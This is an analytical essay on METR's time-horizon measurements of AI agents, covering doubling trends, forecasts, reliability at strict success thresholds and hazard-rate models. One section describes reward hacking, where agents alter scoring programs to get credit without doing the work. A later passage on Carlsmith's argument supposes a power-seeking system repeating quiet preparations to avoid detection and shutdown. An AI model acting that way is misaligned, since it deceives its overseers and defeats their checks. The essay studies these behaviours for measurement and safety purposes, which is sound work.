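METR added long tasks to its suite in January 2026 because the best agents were passing most of its existing tasks. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the 2025 suite to 2.3 times on the enlarged suite. Three months later, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the estimate, so its interval was wider than Opus 4.5's had been before the enlargement.

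The upper limit grows faster than the lower one because the suite lacks tasks long enough to constrain it. If an agent passes nearly every four-hour task, its horizon is clearly longer than four hours. To show that the horizon is below 60 hours, METR would need to see the agent fail tasks of about that length, but the longest task in the suite takes a person about 30 hours.

The suite has few long tasks, and their human completion times are the least reliable. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, one fewer than in the 2025 suite, and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon therefore depends mostly on experts' estimates of how long people would take.

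METR's May 2026 warning covered every measurement above 16 hours, so "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound rather than a point on the trend line. As of August, METR listed no horizon for some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR cautions that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, because its staff is limited and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

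### Runs in which the agent cheats

An agent can get credit for a task without doing it, for example by altering the program that scores its work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for it using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores.

How evaluators score runs in which a model cheats can have a large effect on the measured horizon of a strong model. In June 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such runs. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

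An invented example shows how one set of runs can give such different answers. Suppose an agent passes 9 of 10 runs on four-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks it passes 8 of 10 runs, but it cheats in 4 of those 8. The tester fits METR's curve to the results at these two lengths.

- If a run with cheating counts as a failure, the agent passes 4 of 10 long runs, and its horizon is 13 hours.
- If the tester leaves those runs out, the agent passes 4 of 6, and its horizon is 30 hours.
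- If those runs count as passes, the agent passes 8 of 10, and its horizon is 171 hours.

The last figure is more than ten times the length of the longest task in the example. The agent still passes 8 in 10 of the longest tasks, so the tester has to extend a gently falling curve a long way to estimate where it reaches 50%. If the suite included 100-hour tasks, the agent's results on them would limit how far the three answers could differ.

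Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether an agent does the work its user wanted, but not necessarily for measuring whether it plans. An agent that works out how the tester will mark its work, and then gets the marks another way, may be choosing actions for their results, as Carlsmith's definition requires, but with a different objective from the tester's. It could also be repeating a trick that training rewarded, without anticipating what the trick will achieve. Both would get the same score, so somebody would have to read the runs to tell them apart.

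### The update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues cover publicly available models and abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite (TH2) has tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR also added more open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on those than on coding.

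*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the technology news site The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same account gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

This doubling time lies between METR's January figures of 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023, so it is no evidence that growth has sped up or slowed down. It also fits the earlier record, since a best horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would have reached about 42 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because 16 hours was only a lower limit and the two figures come from different suites.

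METR's original chart, from its 2025 study, showed the horizon doubling every seven months, though news reports often give the figure as four. Four months is closer to METR's later estimates for models released since 2023. A reader who compares 3.6 months with the misreported four will see almost no change, but the best horizon has grown much faster in recent years than the 2025 study's line predicted.

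The longer tasks address the shortage of hard tasks but worsen the shortage of measured human times. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Cost is an obvious obstacle to measuring them. METR usually pays for four attempts per task at $50 to $100 an hour, so timing a 40-hour task would cost $8,000 to $16,000 before bonuses, and a one-month task about $33,000 to $67,000. Some of that money would go to failed attempts, which give no usable time.

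Errors in estimated task times could also distort the trend. If experts tend to guess too high for very long tasks, the newest models' horizons will be too long, while those of older models, which depend on short tasks with measured times, will be about right. The calculated doubling time would then be too short, or too long if experts guess too low. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time is robust for the enlarged suite of January 2026, and in November METR added many more tasks that nobody has timed.

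Newsroom America attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. This method works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and METR built its earlier suites from such tasks. The doubling times may therefore describe progress on the kind of work that AI companies can most easily train their models to do.

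### What a doubling measures

When a horizon doubles, the tasks on which an agent succeeds half the time take people twice as long. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the first study, suggests that agents often struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. If so, an agent with a longer horizon is mainly better at keeping a sequence going, which is something like planning.

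That reading doesn't fit all of the data. The horizon doubled about four times from the first GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About three of those doublings fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were barely harder for AIs.

Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability*, that nobody can measure AI capability on the kind of scale needed to say that AI is improving exponentially or that a new model was a big leap. Such claims need what he calls an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Degrees Celsius are an interval scale for temperature, because going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 30 to 31. Every AI benchmark measures something related to capability, but a small step in the score could correspond to a large step in capability or to almost none.

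Lewis accepts that benchmarks can rank models. A model that scores higher is probably better at the underlying ability, just as a runner who finishes first is faster than the one who finishes second. But the finishing order doesn't show how much faster. For some abilities, the size of a gain in score differs sharply from the size of its effect. Lewis argues that an AI that made a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts would already change the world, and that raising its success rate after that would add relatively little.

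The choice of scale can even determine whether progress seems to be speeding up. Suppose six models appear at equal intervals, with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. Progress is accelerating when measured in hours, because each model adds more than the one before, but it is steady when measured in doublings. On METR's curve with b = 1, the models' success rates on four-hour tasks would be 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%, so progress on that measure speeds up a little at first and then slows down.

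METR can reasonably reply that human time has a proper scale. Eight hours is twice as long as four, so "the horizon doubled" is a meaningful statement, and it is enough for someone who wants to know when agents will finish month-long software tasks. Lewis's objection applies when people read the chart as a measure of general ability. A doubled horizon doesn't imply that AI is twice as capable as it was four months ago, or that it plans twice as well. At most, a doubling could show that the newer model plans better, and only if planning, rather than knowledge or accuracy, accounts for the longer horizon.

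### Extending the line

A forecaster needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and a target to turn the trend into a date. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for reaching their target of one month of work (167 hours) is mid-2029, and Infobae gives a range of late 2028 to early 2031. Some readers found this alarmingly soon, but Second Thoughts argued that the study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of the time.

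Later measurements bring forward the projected date for month-long tasks. From 16 hours in May 2026, the best horizon needs 3.4 more doublings to reach 167 hours, about a month of work. That would happen in early 2028 if it doubled every 196 days, in summer 2027 at 131 days, and in March 2027 at 89 days. Reaching 2,000 hours, about a year of work, would take seven doublings, which gives early 2030 at the slowest rate and January 2028 at the fastest. The choice among METR's doubling times therefore shifts the date by about one year for month-long tasks and two years for year-long tasks.

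Errors in the horizon have a smaller effect on the forecast date. ErnestScribbler's figure for a shared error in the human times is a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the rate in the November update. The gap between METR's contractors and its own engineers is a factor of 5 to 18. If every horizon were too long by that much, the best models would reach the target 8 to 15 months later than forecast. Naam notes that even a hundredfold error is only about seven doublings, which would take roughly two years. He doesn't find this reassuring, because he thinks the horizon for real work is also growing more slowly.

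A forecaster must also choose which curve to fit. On its measurements page, METR defends an exponential. A straight line in hours and a hyperbola, which climbs towards infinity at a fixed date, both fit the data up to March 2025 much worse. METR rejects a logistic curve, which would level off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so the data can't show where the plateau would be. These tests explain METR's choice of curve better than they predict how long growth will continue, and Moss found that several curves fit the later data about equally well.

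*AI 2027* used a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. In August 2025 this curve seemed to be failing. tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another forum member called this strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, which reached 4 hours by the end of 2025, and did not see how any model could reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year.

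The curve was only a few months too early at that point. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 4 hours in early 2026. After that, the measurements fell behind the curve. The scenario projected tasks lasting months by November 2026 and more than a year by the end of 2027, while press reports of METR's update give about a week. Within about 15 months, the forecast had looked refuted, then nearly right, then wrong again. To go from 4 hours in April to 167 in November, the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks.

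When METR has no measurement for a model, some forecasters estimate its horizon from other benchmarks. A common source is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single general score that the research organisation Epoch AI gives each model. Naam reports that among models in METR's sample, a rise of about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. By this rule, a model that scores 15 points higher would have a horizon eight times as long. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index that Anthropic keeps for its own models, and estimated that the most powerful AI models available could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

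Todd's estimate is close to the working-week horizon the press reported for GPT-6 Astra. But it depends on a relationship forecasters observed among models with much shorter horizons, and the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a reason to doubt that such a relationship stays constant. Naam mainly objects that these conversions give horizons dozens of times longer than those he finds in real work.

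Extending any of these lines also assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue. Naam reports that METR studied progress inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that research done with AI's help probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. If METR is right, better models are helping to build their successors, and the doubling time could keep shrinking. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. To the extent that spending is the cause, extending the trend assumes that AI companies will keep increasing their budgets at the recent pace.

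## What changes between 50% and 99% success

Most forecasts based on METR's chart use the 50% horizon. People who delegate a day's work usually want a much higher success rate, and a plan with many steps may need almost every step to work. An agent's horizon is shorter at stricter success thresholds, but how much shorter depends largely on the curve the analyst assumes for how success falls with task length.

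### Why METR reports 50% and not 99%

The 50% point is the easiest to estimate because an agent both passes and fails often on tasks near that length, so a modest number of runs is enough. At 99%, nearly every run is a pass, and the estimate depends on a handful of failures. METR now runs an agent six times on each task. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time passes all six runs in 94% of cases, and one that succeeds 90% of the time does so in 53% of cases, so six runs do little to distinguish the two.

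Testing more tasks would help, but in its January note METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very diverse tasks in each band of task length, more than its whole suite contained. These tasks would also have to be very short, since agents only come close to 99% success on short tasks. METR finds such tasks harder to design and to time people on.

Faulty tasks also make a 99% horizon harder to measure. If the scoring program wrongly rejected correct work on 2% of the tasks, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

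METR publishes 80% horizons, and Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal records uses the same threshold. METR calculates its 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, which has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. If an agent improves only on long tasks, its curve flattens and its 80% horizon can fall, even though it got no worse at any task. METR expects horizons at stricter thresholds to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, partly because Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%.

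### Inability and inconsistency

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, or that it succeeds on every task half the time. METR found a mix of the two for GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

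The 50% rate therefore reflects both tasks the agent can't do and tasks it completes only some of the time. The table compares an agent like GPT-5 with one that has a 50% chance of success on every task, assuming that GPT-5 succeeds in half its runs on tasks where its results vary.

| Outcome on a randomly chosen task | Agent like GPT-5 | Even chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 50% | 50% |
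| Two runs both succeed | 42% | 25% |
| Eight runs all succeed | 33% | 0.4% |
| At least one of eight runs succeeds | 67% | 99.6% |

Both agents would have the same 50% horizon. The agent like GPT-5 would be much more dependable on tasks it has already done several times, but it would gain much less from extra attempts.

An agent that fails a two-hour task every time may be unable to plan it, or may lack a piece of knowledge or a tool. If an agent sometimes succeeds without cheating or guessing, it can choose and carry out the necessary steps, so its failures are evidence of how reliably it plans or executes them.

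Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which also makes "the 80% horizon" ambiguous. It could mean the length at which the agent passes 80% of runs averaged over all tasks of that length, or the length at which it passes 80% of runs on a task of typical difficulty. Moss's claim that METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of ten comes from this ambiguity. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) summarises his analysis as showing that the two readings differ by about that much.

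### Claude Opus 4.5 at stricter thresholds

On the 2025 suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the longest METR had published at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The large jump at 50% success was therefore almost absent at 80%.

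METR's logistic formula, solved for the task length t at which an agent succeeds with probability p, becomes

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Here h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. At 80% the term in brackets is 1/4. With times in minutes, 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/b), so b is about 0.58. At 99% the term is 1/99, and t is about 7 seconds.

A simpler curve assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing irrecoverably in each minute of task length. The chance of success then halves with every additional 289 minutes.

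| Success threshold | Logistic curve | Constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

The constant hazard rate model overestimates the 80% time horizon by a factor of more than three. It predicts a 94% chance of success on a 27-minute task, where METR's estimate is 80%. On long tasks, it predicts much lower success rates than the logistic curve, such as 6% compared with 30% on a 20-hour task.

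Both 99% figures are extrapolations, and they differ by a factor of nearly 40. The tasks in METR's suite that take about seven seconds are single-step knowledge questions, so even an accurate 99% horizon of that length would not measure planning.

METR attributes the flatness of its curves to agents' occasional failures on very easy tasks. The logistic formula predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so a few failures force the fit towards a gentler slope, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. To measure this effect, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. Although the edited results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

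Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March generally lowered 80% horizons, so the published 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 was probably too low. The gap between its 50% and 80% horizons may be narrower than the worked case suggests, which would make its 99% horizon longer than 7 seconds.

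### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's first results. The idea comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. A radioactive atom, the standard example, has the same chance of decaying in the next minute however long it has lasted, so half of any sample decays in a fixed time, the half-life. If agents fail in this way, an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life, measured in human working time.

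Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole. On this model, one 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains how an agent can have an eight-hour horizon without having a 16-hour one.

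If the hazard rate is constant, the horizons at different success rates have fixed ratios. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by ten. Using the 2025 study's seven-month doubling time, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. With the 3.6-month doubling time that the press reported in November 2026, the delay would be about 22 months.

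The evidence for Ord's proposal was suggestive. Kwa and colleagues had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, while Ord's model predicts 0.32. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as the logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two. He did not formally compare the fits, and he asked for someone to do so.

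Ord took a constant hazard rate as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier errors, since an agent that recovered well would not fail a whole task because of one bad subtask. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, they succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting 1.5 hours. A constant hazard rate would then mean about 6% success at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting mistakes, though Ord pointed out that a group mixing stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern. He added that a mix of easier and harder tasks could also produce this pattern in an agent's results.

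### Falling hazard rates

Hamilton (2026) ran a comparison with the standard next step in survival analysis, the Weibull curve, which has the form

p(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale and k, the shape, determines how the hazard rate changes during a task. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is Ord's. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises.

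Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for people. If this describes what happens during a task, people who get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while agents keep failing at a higher rate throughout. Larger models had a lower overall risk of failure, but their shape was no closer to the human one. Hamilton warned against reading too much into this, because the early models had failed so quickly that there was little data to fit.

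These results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Compared with what his earlier model predicted, agents are therefore more likely to succeed on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and less likely to succeed on shorter ones.

Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an outstanding 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A low Weibull shape parameter, like that of humans, would have explained the gap. A Weibull curve through the two published horizons has a shape of about 0.48, but Hamilton's fit gave a shape similar to other agents'. Ord suggested that the data for any one model are noisy. The mismatch may also arise because the 27 minutes came from METR's logistic curve. Failures on easy tasks flatten that curve, whereas Hamilton fitted the results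 directly.

Hamilton's comparison of the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve was inconclusive, as each fitted better for seven of the 14 models. The two curves are nearly identical between 20% and 80% success and diverge outside that range. Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". According to Hamilton, telling the curves apart at failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks.

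### What a curve over many tasks cannot show

If tasks differ in difficulty, a curve with a shape below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at every length. Its hazard rate is constant on both, with a half-life of 16 hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones. Overall, it completes 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant hazard rate starting from 73% would give 53%, 28% and 8% for the longer tasks. The overall success rate falls more slowly because the longer tasks that the agent completes are increasingly the easy ones, not because its risk of failure falls during any task. At eight hours, nearly all the tasks it completes are easy.

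Zhao, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, proves that this problem is general. Any logistic horizon curve with b of 1 or less could come from tasks that all have constant hazard rates or from tasks on which the risk rises, so measuring the same curve more precisely would not help tell them apart. The value of b is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

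In the example, two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed 58% of the time, the same rate as a single run of a two-hour task. The rates match because the hazard rate is constant, which makes two fresh hours as risky as two consecutive ones. If the risk fell during a task, the second hour of a long task would be safer than a fresh first hour, so the two-hour run would be more likely to succeed than both one-hour runs together. If the risk rose, it would be less likely to.

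Zhao applied this comparison to METR's public records of individual runs. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the 2025 suite, two runs of a task both succeeded about as often as one run on a task 1.35 times as long, with an interval from 1.1 to 1.7. This ratio would be 2 if the hazard rate were constant, and larger if the rate fell as the task went on. The interval was entirely below 2 for the five strongest models on that suite, and no model on either suite had an interval entirely above 2. These results remove the main evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, and they suggest that the risk rises for the strongest models.

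There are several reasons not to conclude that the risk does rise:

- Runs launched at the same time may share a fault, such as a server problem, which makes them succeed or fail together. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches, but this does not remove faults that several batches share.
- The method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which METR's data cannot confirm.
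- On the enlarged suite, the interval was below 2 for nine of the ten strongest models in the main analysis, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.
- Difficulty for an AI may simply grow faster than human time, without any change in risk during a task.

Zhao also reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, though Zhao checked the results personally. A more direct test would run agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths. It could show whether an agent's early errors make later failure more likely, which would help measure its ability to revise a plan.

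### Studies that repeat the same task

An early result on reliability over repeated runs comes from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that deal with customers. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report in *Beyond pass@1* that OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on its retail tasks 61% of the time in a single run, but succeeded in all of eight runs only 25% of the time. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, GPT-4o would have succeeded in all eight runs only 2% of the time. So it must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and inconsistently on many others, much like GPT-5 on METR's tasks.

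Most τ-bench tasks are short, so Khanal and colleagues tested how reliability changes with task length. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four bands of estimated human time, from under five minutes to over two hours. They ran ten openly available models three times on each task with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

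Models rarely completed the longest tasks in full, so they also received partial credit for subtasks. The average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a human was therefore a much better predictor of scores in software engineering than in document processing. The ranking of models also changed between medium and very long tasks, so the best model for half-hour tasks may not be the best for tasks that take a day.

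Khanal and colleagues also looked for what they call meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress. Their detector flags a sudden increase in the variety of an agent's last five tool calls. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to these models trying more ambitious strategies with many steps. If that is right, more planning can make an agent less reliable. But the detector cannot distinguish a confused agent from one that has reached a part of its plan that needs several tools. It would also miss an agent that keeps repeating one call, a failure that Kwa and colleagues often found in GPT-4.

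A scaffold that gave the agents a memory of earlier events did not help any of the ten models on long tasks. The human times in this study are estimates that the researchers checked against their own times on a sample. Three runs per task are too few to draw conclusions about 99% reliability.

Zhao cites a study by Merlet Echavarría that used METR's own tasks to measure the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four runs. On average, the usual 50% horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. It would be four times as long if agents had a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, and the same length if agents either always or never succeeded at a given task. At the average ratio, an agent with a ten-hour horizon would have about a four-hour horizon for a user who needs four correct results in a row.

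### Plans that allow retries and plans that do not

Which success threshold matters for a plan depends on what happens after a failure. The table shows the chance of completing a 20-step plan in which every step must work, assuming the agent has the same chance of success on every attempt at every step.

| Chance per attempt | One failure ends the plan | Up to three attempts per step | Up to five attempts per step |
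|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 7% | 53% |
| 80% | 1% | 85% | 99% |
| 99% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a plan has about 20 steps and one failure ends it, the agent needs about a 97% chance of success on each step to have an even chance of finishing. The 50% horizon is then almost irrelevant, because the agent's success depends on its horizon at 97% or above, which nobody has measured.

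If the agent can retry, a 50% chance per step may be enough. Ten attempts at each step would raise the chance of finishing to 98%, and this may be practical because agents usually work several times faster than people. But a person or the agent has to notice each failure, and the failure must not prevent another attempt. METR gives this as a reason why a 50% horizon does not show which work people can delegate, since some tasks where mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. It adds that halving the number of human interventions may not halve the labour, because the remaining failures will probably be more complicated to fix.

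Retrying also helps only with steps that the agent sometimes gets right. If a third of the steps were beyond the agent, as a third of the two-hour tasks were for GPT-5, only about one 20-step plan in 3,300 would contain no impossible step, and retrying could not complete the others. The agent would have to notice that a step was hopeless and find another way to reach the goal, which is much closer to what Carlsmith means by planning than retrying is. A horizon doesn't measure how well an agent does this, because a task it passes after changing course counts the same as one it passes straight away.

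The dispute over hazard rates also affects whether dividing work into short, checked pieces helps. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and its user splits the task into two four-hour halves. With a constant hazard rate, the chance that both halves succeed on the first attempt is still 50%. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, about what Hamilton found, it falls to 40%, since each half begins with a risky early period. With a shape of 2, close to Zhao's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, it rises to 71%. Checking at the halfway point lets the user retry a failed half in all three cases, but splitting the task reduces first-attempt failures only in the last.

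Plans that leave no room for error and plans that can be retried are both relevant to Carlsmith's argument. If people catch a system trying to gain power, they may shut it down, so a plan with many steps that people could notice would need something like 99% reliability on each step. A system could repeat quiet preparations until they worked, so a 50% horizon is a better guide to those. The planning condition requires only that a system make and execute plans, and people often carry out plans that fail. A very short 99% horizon is therefore a reason to doubt that an agent could complete a long plan with no room for error, but not to doubt that it plans.

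## Task length outside software

METR's horizons describe work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Carlsmith's argument concerns a wider set of abilities, including persuasion and political strategy. An agent that can carry out a plan over a week of programming might not be able to do the same in a week of negotiation. Researchers have estimated horizons in some other fields, usually from much rougher data.

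### Why METR tests mostly software

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can check. Programming suits both requirements because a test environment can hold every file a task needs, and a script can run the finished code to check whether it works. METR can therefore run the same task many times with little effort and give people and agents the same starting point.

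David Rein, the METR researcher whom AXRP interviewed, gave two more reasons. First, the dangers METR worries about most depend on what AI can do in software, cybersecurity and AI research. Agents that could do AI research unaided, for example, could help build more capable successors. Second, AI companies concentrate on these fields. Rein accepted that testing AI where companies try hardest overestimates its abilities elsewhere. He thought that if the companies' methods are general, extending them to other work may mostly take commercial effort, but he called this an open question.

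Task length is also hard to compare across fields because an hour of one kind of work can demand much more knowledge than an hour of another. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that someone who can solve a simple differential equation may do so in about the time someone else takes to multiply 67 by 34 by hand. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out. Models can answer mathematics olympiad questions that very few people can, yet they often fail at chores slightly harder than booking a flight. He hopes task length comes closer to measuring the number of actions a task requires, and so "something like agency".

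If Rein is right, horizons in law and software would be comparable, because both would roughly measure how many actions an agent can carry out in sequence. He was tentative about this, and METR's own suite has exceptions. He said that one of its cryptography tasks is long more because of the expertise it needs than the number of steps.

### METR's study of other fields

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR checked whether its software results were an outlier. It fitted a version of the logistic curve to nine existing benchmarks and used a different method for records of Tesla cars driving themselves. METR mostly reused published scores instead of running agents again, and it chose benchmarks for which it could find scores for many leading models and make some estimate of how long the tasks take people.

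| Field | Benchmark | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | SWE-bench Verified | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| Programming puzzles | LiveCodeBench | A rule of thumb for easy, medium and hard problems |
| Mathematics contests | Mock AIME | The exam's time limit, shared out among its questions |
| Mathematics problems | MATH | One METR researcher's own times |
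| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Estimates by two experts |
| Operating a computer through its screen | OSWorld | Length of human demonstrations |
| Using websites | WebArena | Published records of human attempts |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME | Length of the video |
| Robot handling | RLBench | Length of demonstrations |
| Driving | Tesla records | Distance driven, converted into time at assumed speeds |

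The human completion times for MATH, LiveCodeBench and Mock AIME are much less reliable than the ones in METR's own suite. For MATH, Thomas Kwa timed himself on questions until he had enough examples at each difficulty level, and got 24 of 28 right. For LiveCodeBench, he assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his own practice for job interviews. For Mock AIME, he assumed that the longest of the exam's 15 questions takes five times as long as the shortest.

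On OSWorld and the two mathematics benchmarks, METR increased the human completion times to account for failed attempts. The adjusted figure is the expected total time if people attempted the task one after another until somebody succeeded. On OSWorld, people succeed about 72% of the time, so a task that takes 112 seconds counts as about 155 seconds. METR did not adjust the times for its own suite, where it thought many people had failed for reasons that do not apply to models. It warned that this may make its software horizons look too short by comparison.

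Many benchmarks have only one published overall score per model, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. In those cases METR used the average steepness from its own suite, where a model's odds of success are divided by about 1.8 each time the time a task takes humans doubles.

Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person ten minutes, and a model passes 80% of them. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, and at METR's assumed rate they fall to even after about 2.3 doublings of task length, so the model's horizon is about 50 minutes. If the odds really fell by a factor of 3 with each doubling, the horizon would be only 24 minutes. METR saw this kind of error when it tested the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, where difficulty rises with length much faster than on its own suite, and the shortcut gave OpenAI's o4-mini a horizon that was much too long. On METR's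 own tasks, though, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of those from the proper method.

### Horizons differed more than growth rates

In 2025, the best models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on programming, mathematics contests and science questions. These horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's software suite was in the middle of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months.

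On OSWorld and WebArena, which test agents on operating a computer or a website, the best horizons in March 2025 were roughly two minutes, about 50 times shorter than on the other benchmarks. They were growing at a similar rate, and METR estimated that they were about two years behind. This is consistent with the size of the gap, since a factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months each. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses OSWorld to argue that horizons can differ between tasks by many orders of magnitude. People scored about 73% on OSWorld tasks that took them a median of 112 seconds, while the best systems of the time scored a little over 40%.

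Driving improved much more slowly. METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task, and assumed a constant failure rate, as Ord did for agents. Under that assumption, the horizon is about 0.69 times the average time between interventions. It took about 20 months to double, compared with about three months for Mock AIME. At those rates, the driving horizon would grow by half in a year and the mathematics horizon sixteenfold. METR noted that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so this slow trend may not hold for self-driving cars in general.

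At the other extreme, the study cites Tamay Besiroglu's remark that chess engines plausibly have time horizons of years. Like AlphaGo, a chess engine plans with a model of only its game board, so a system can have a very long horizon without strategic awareness.

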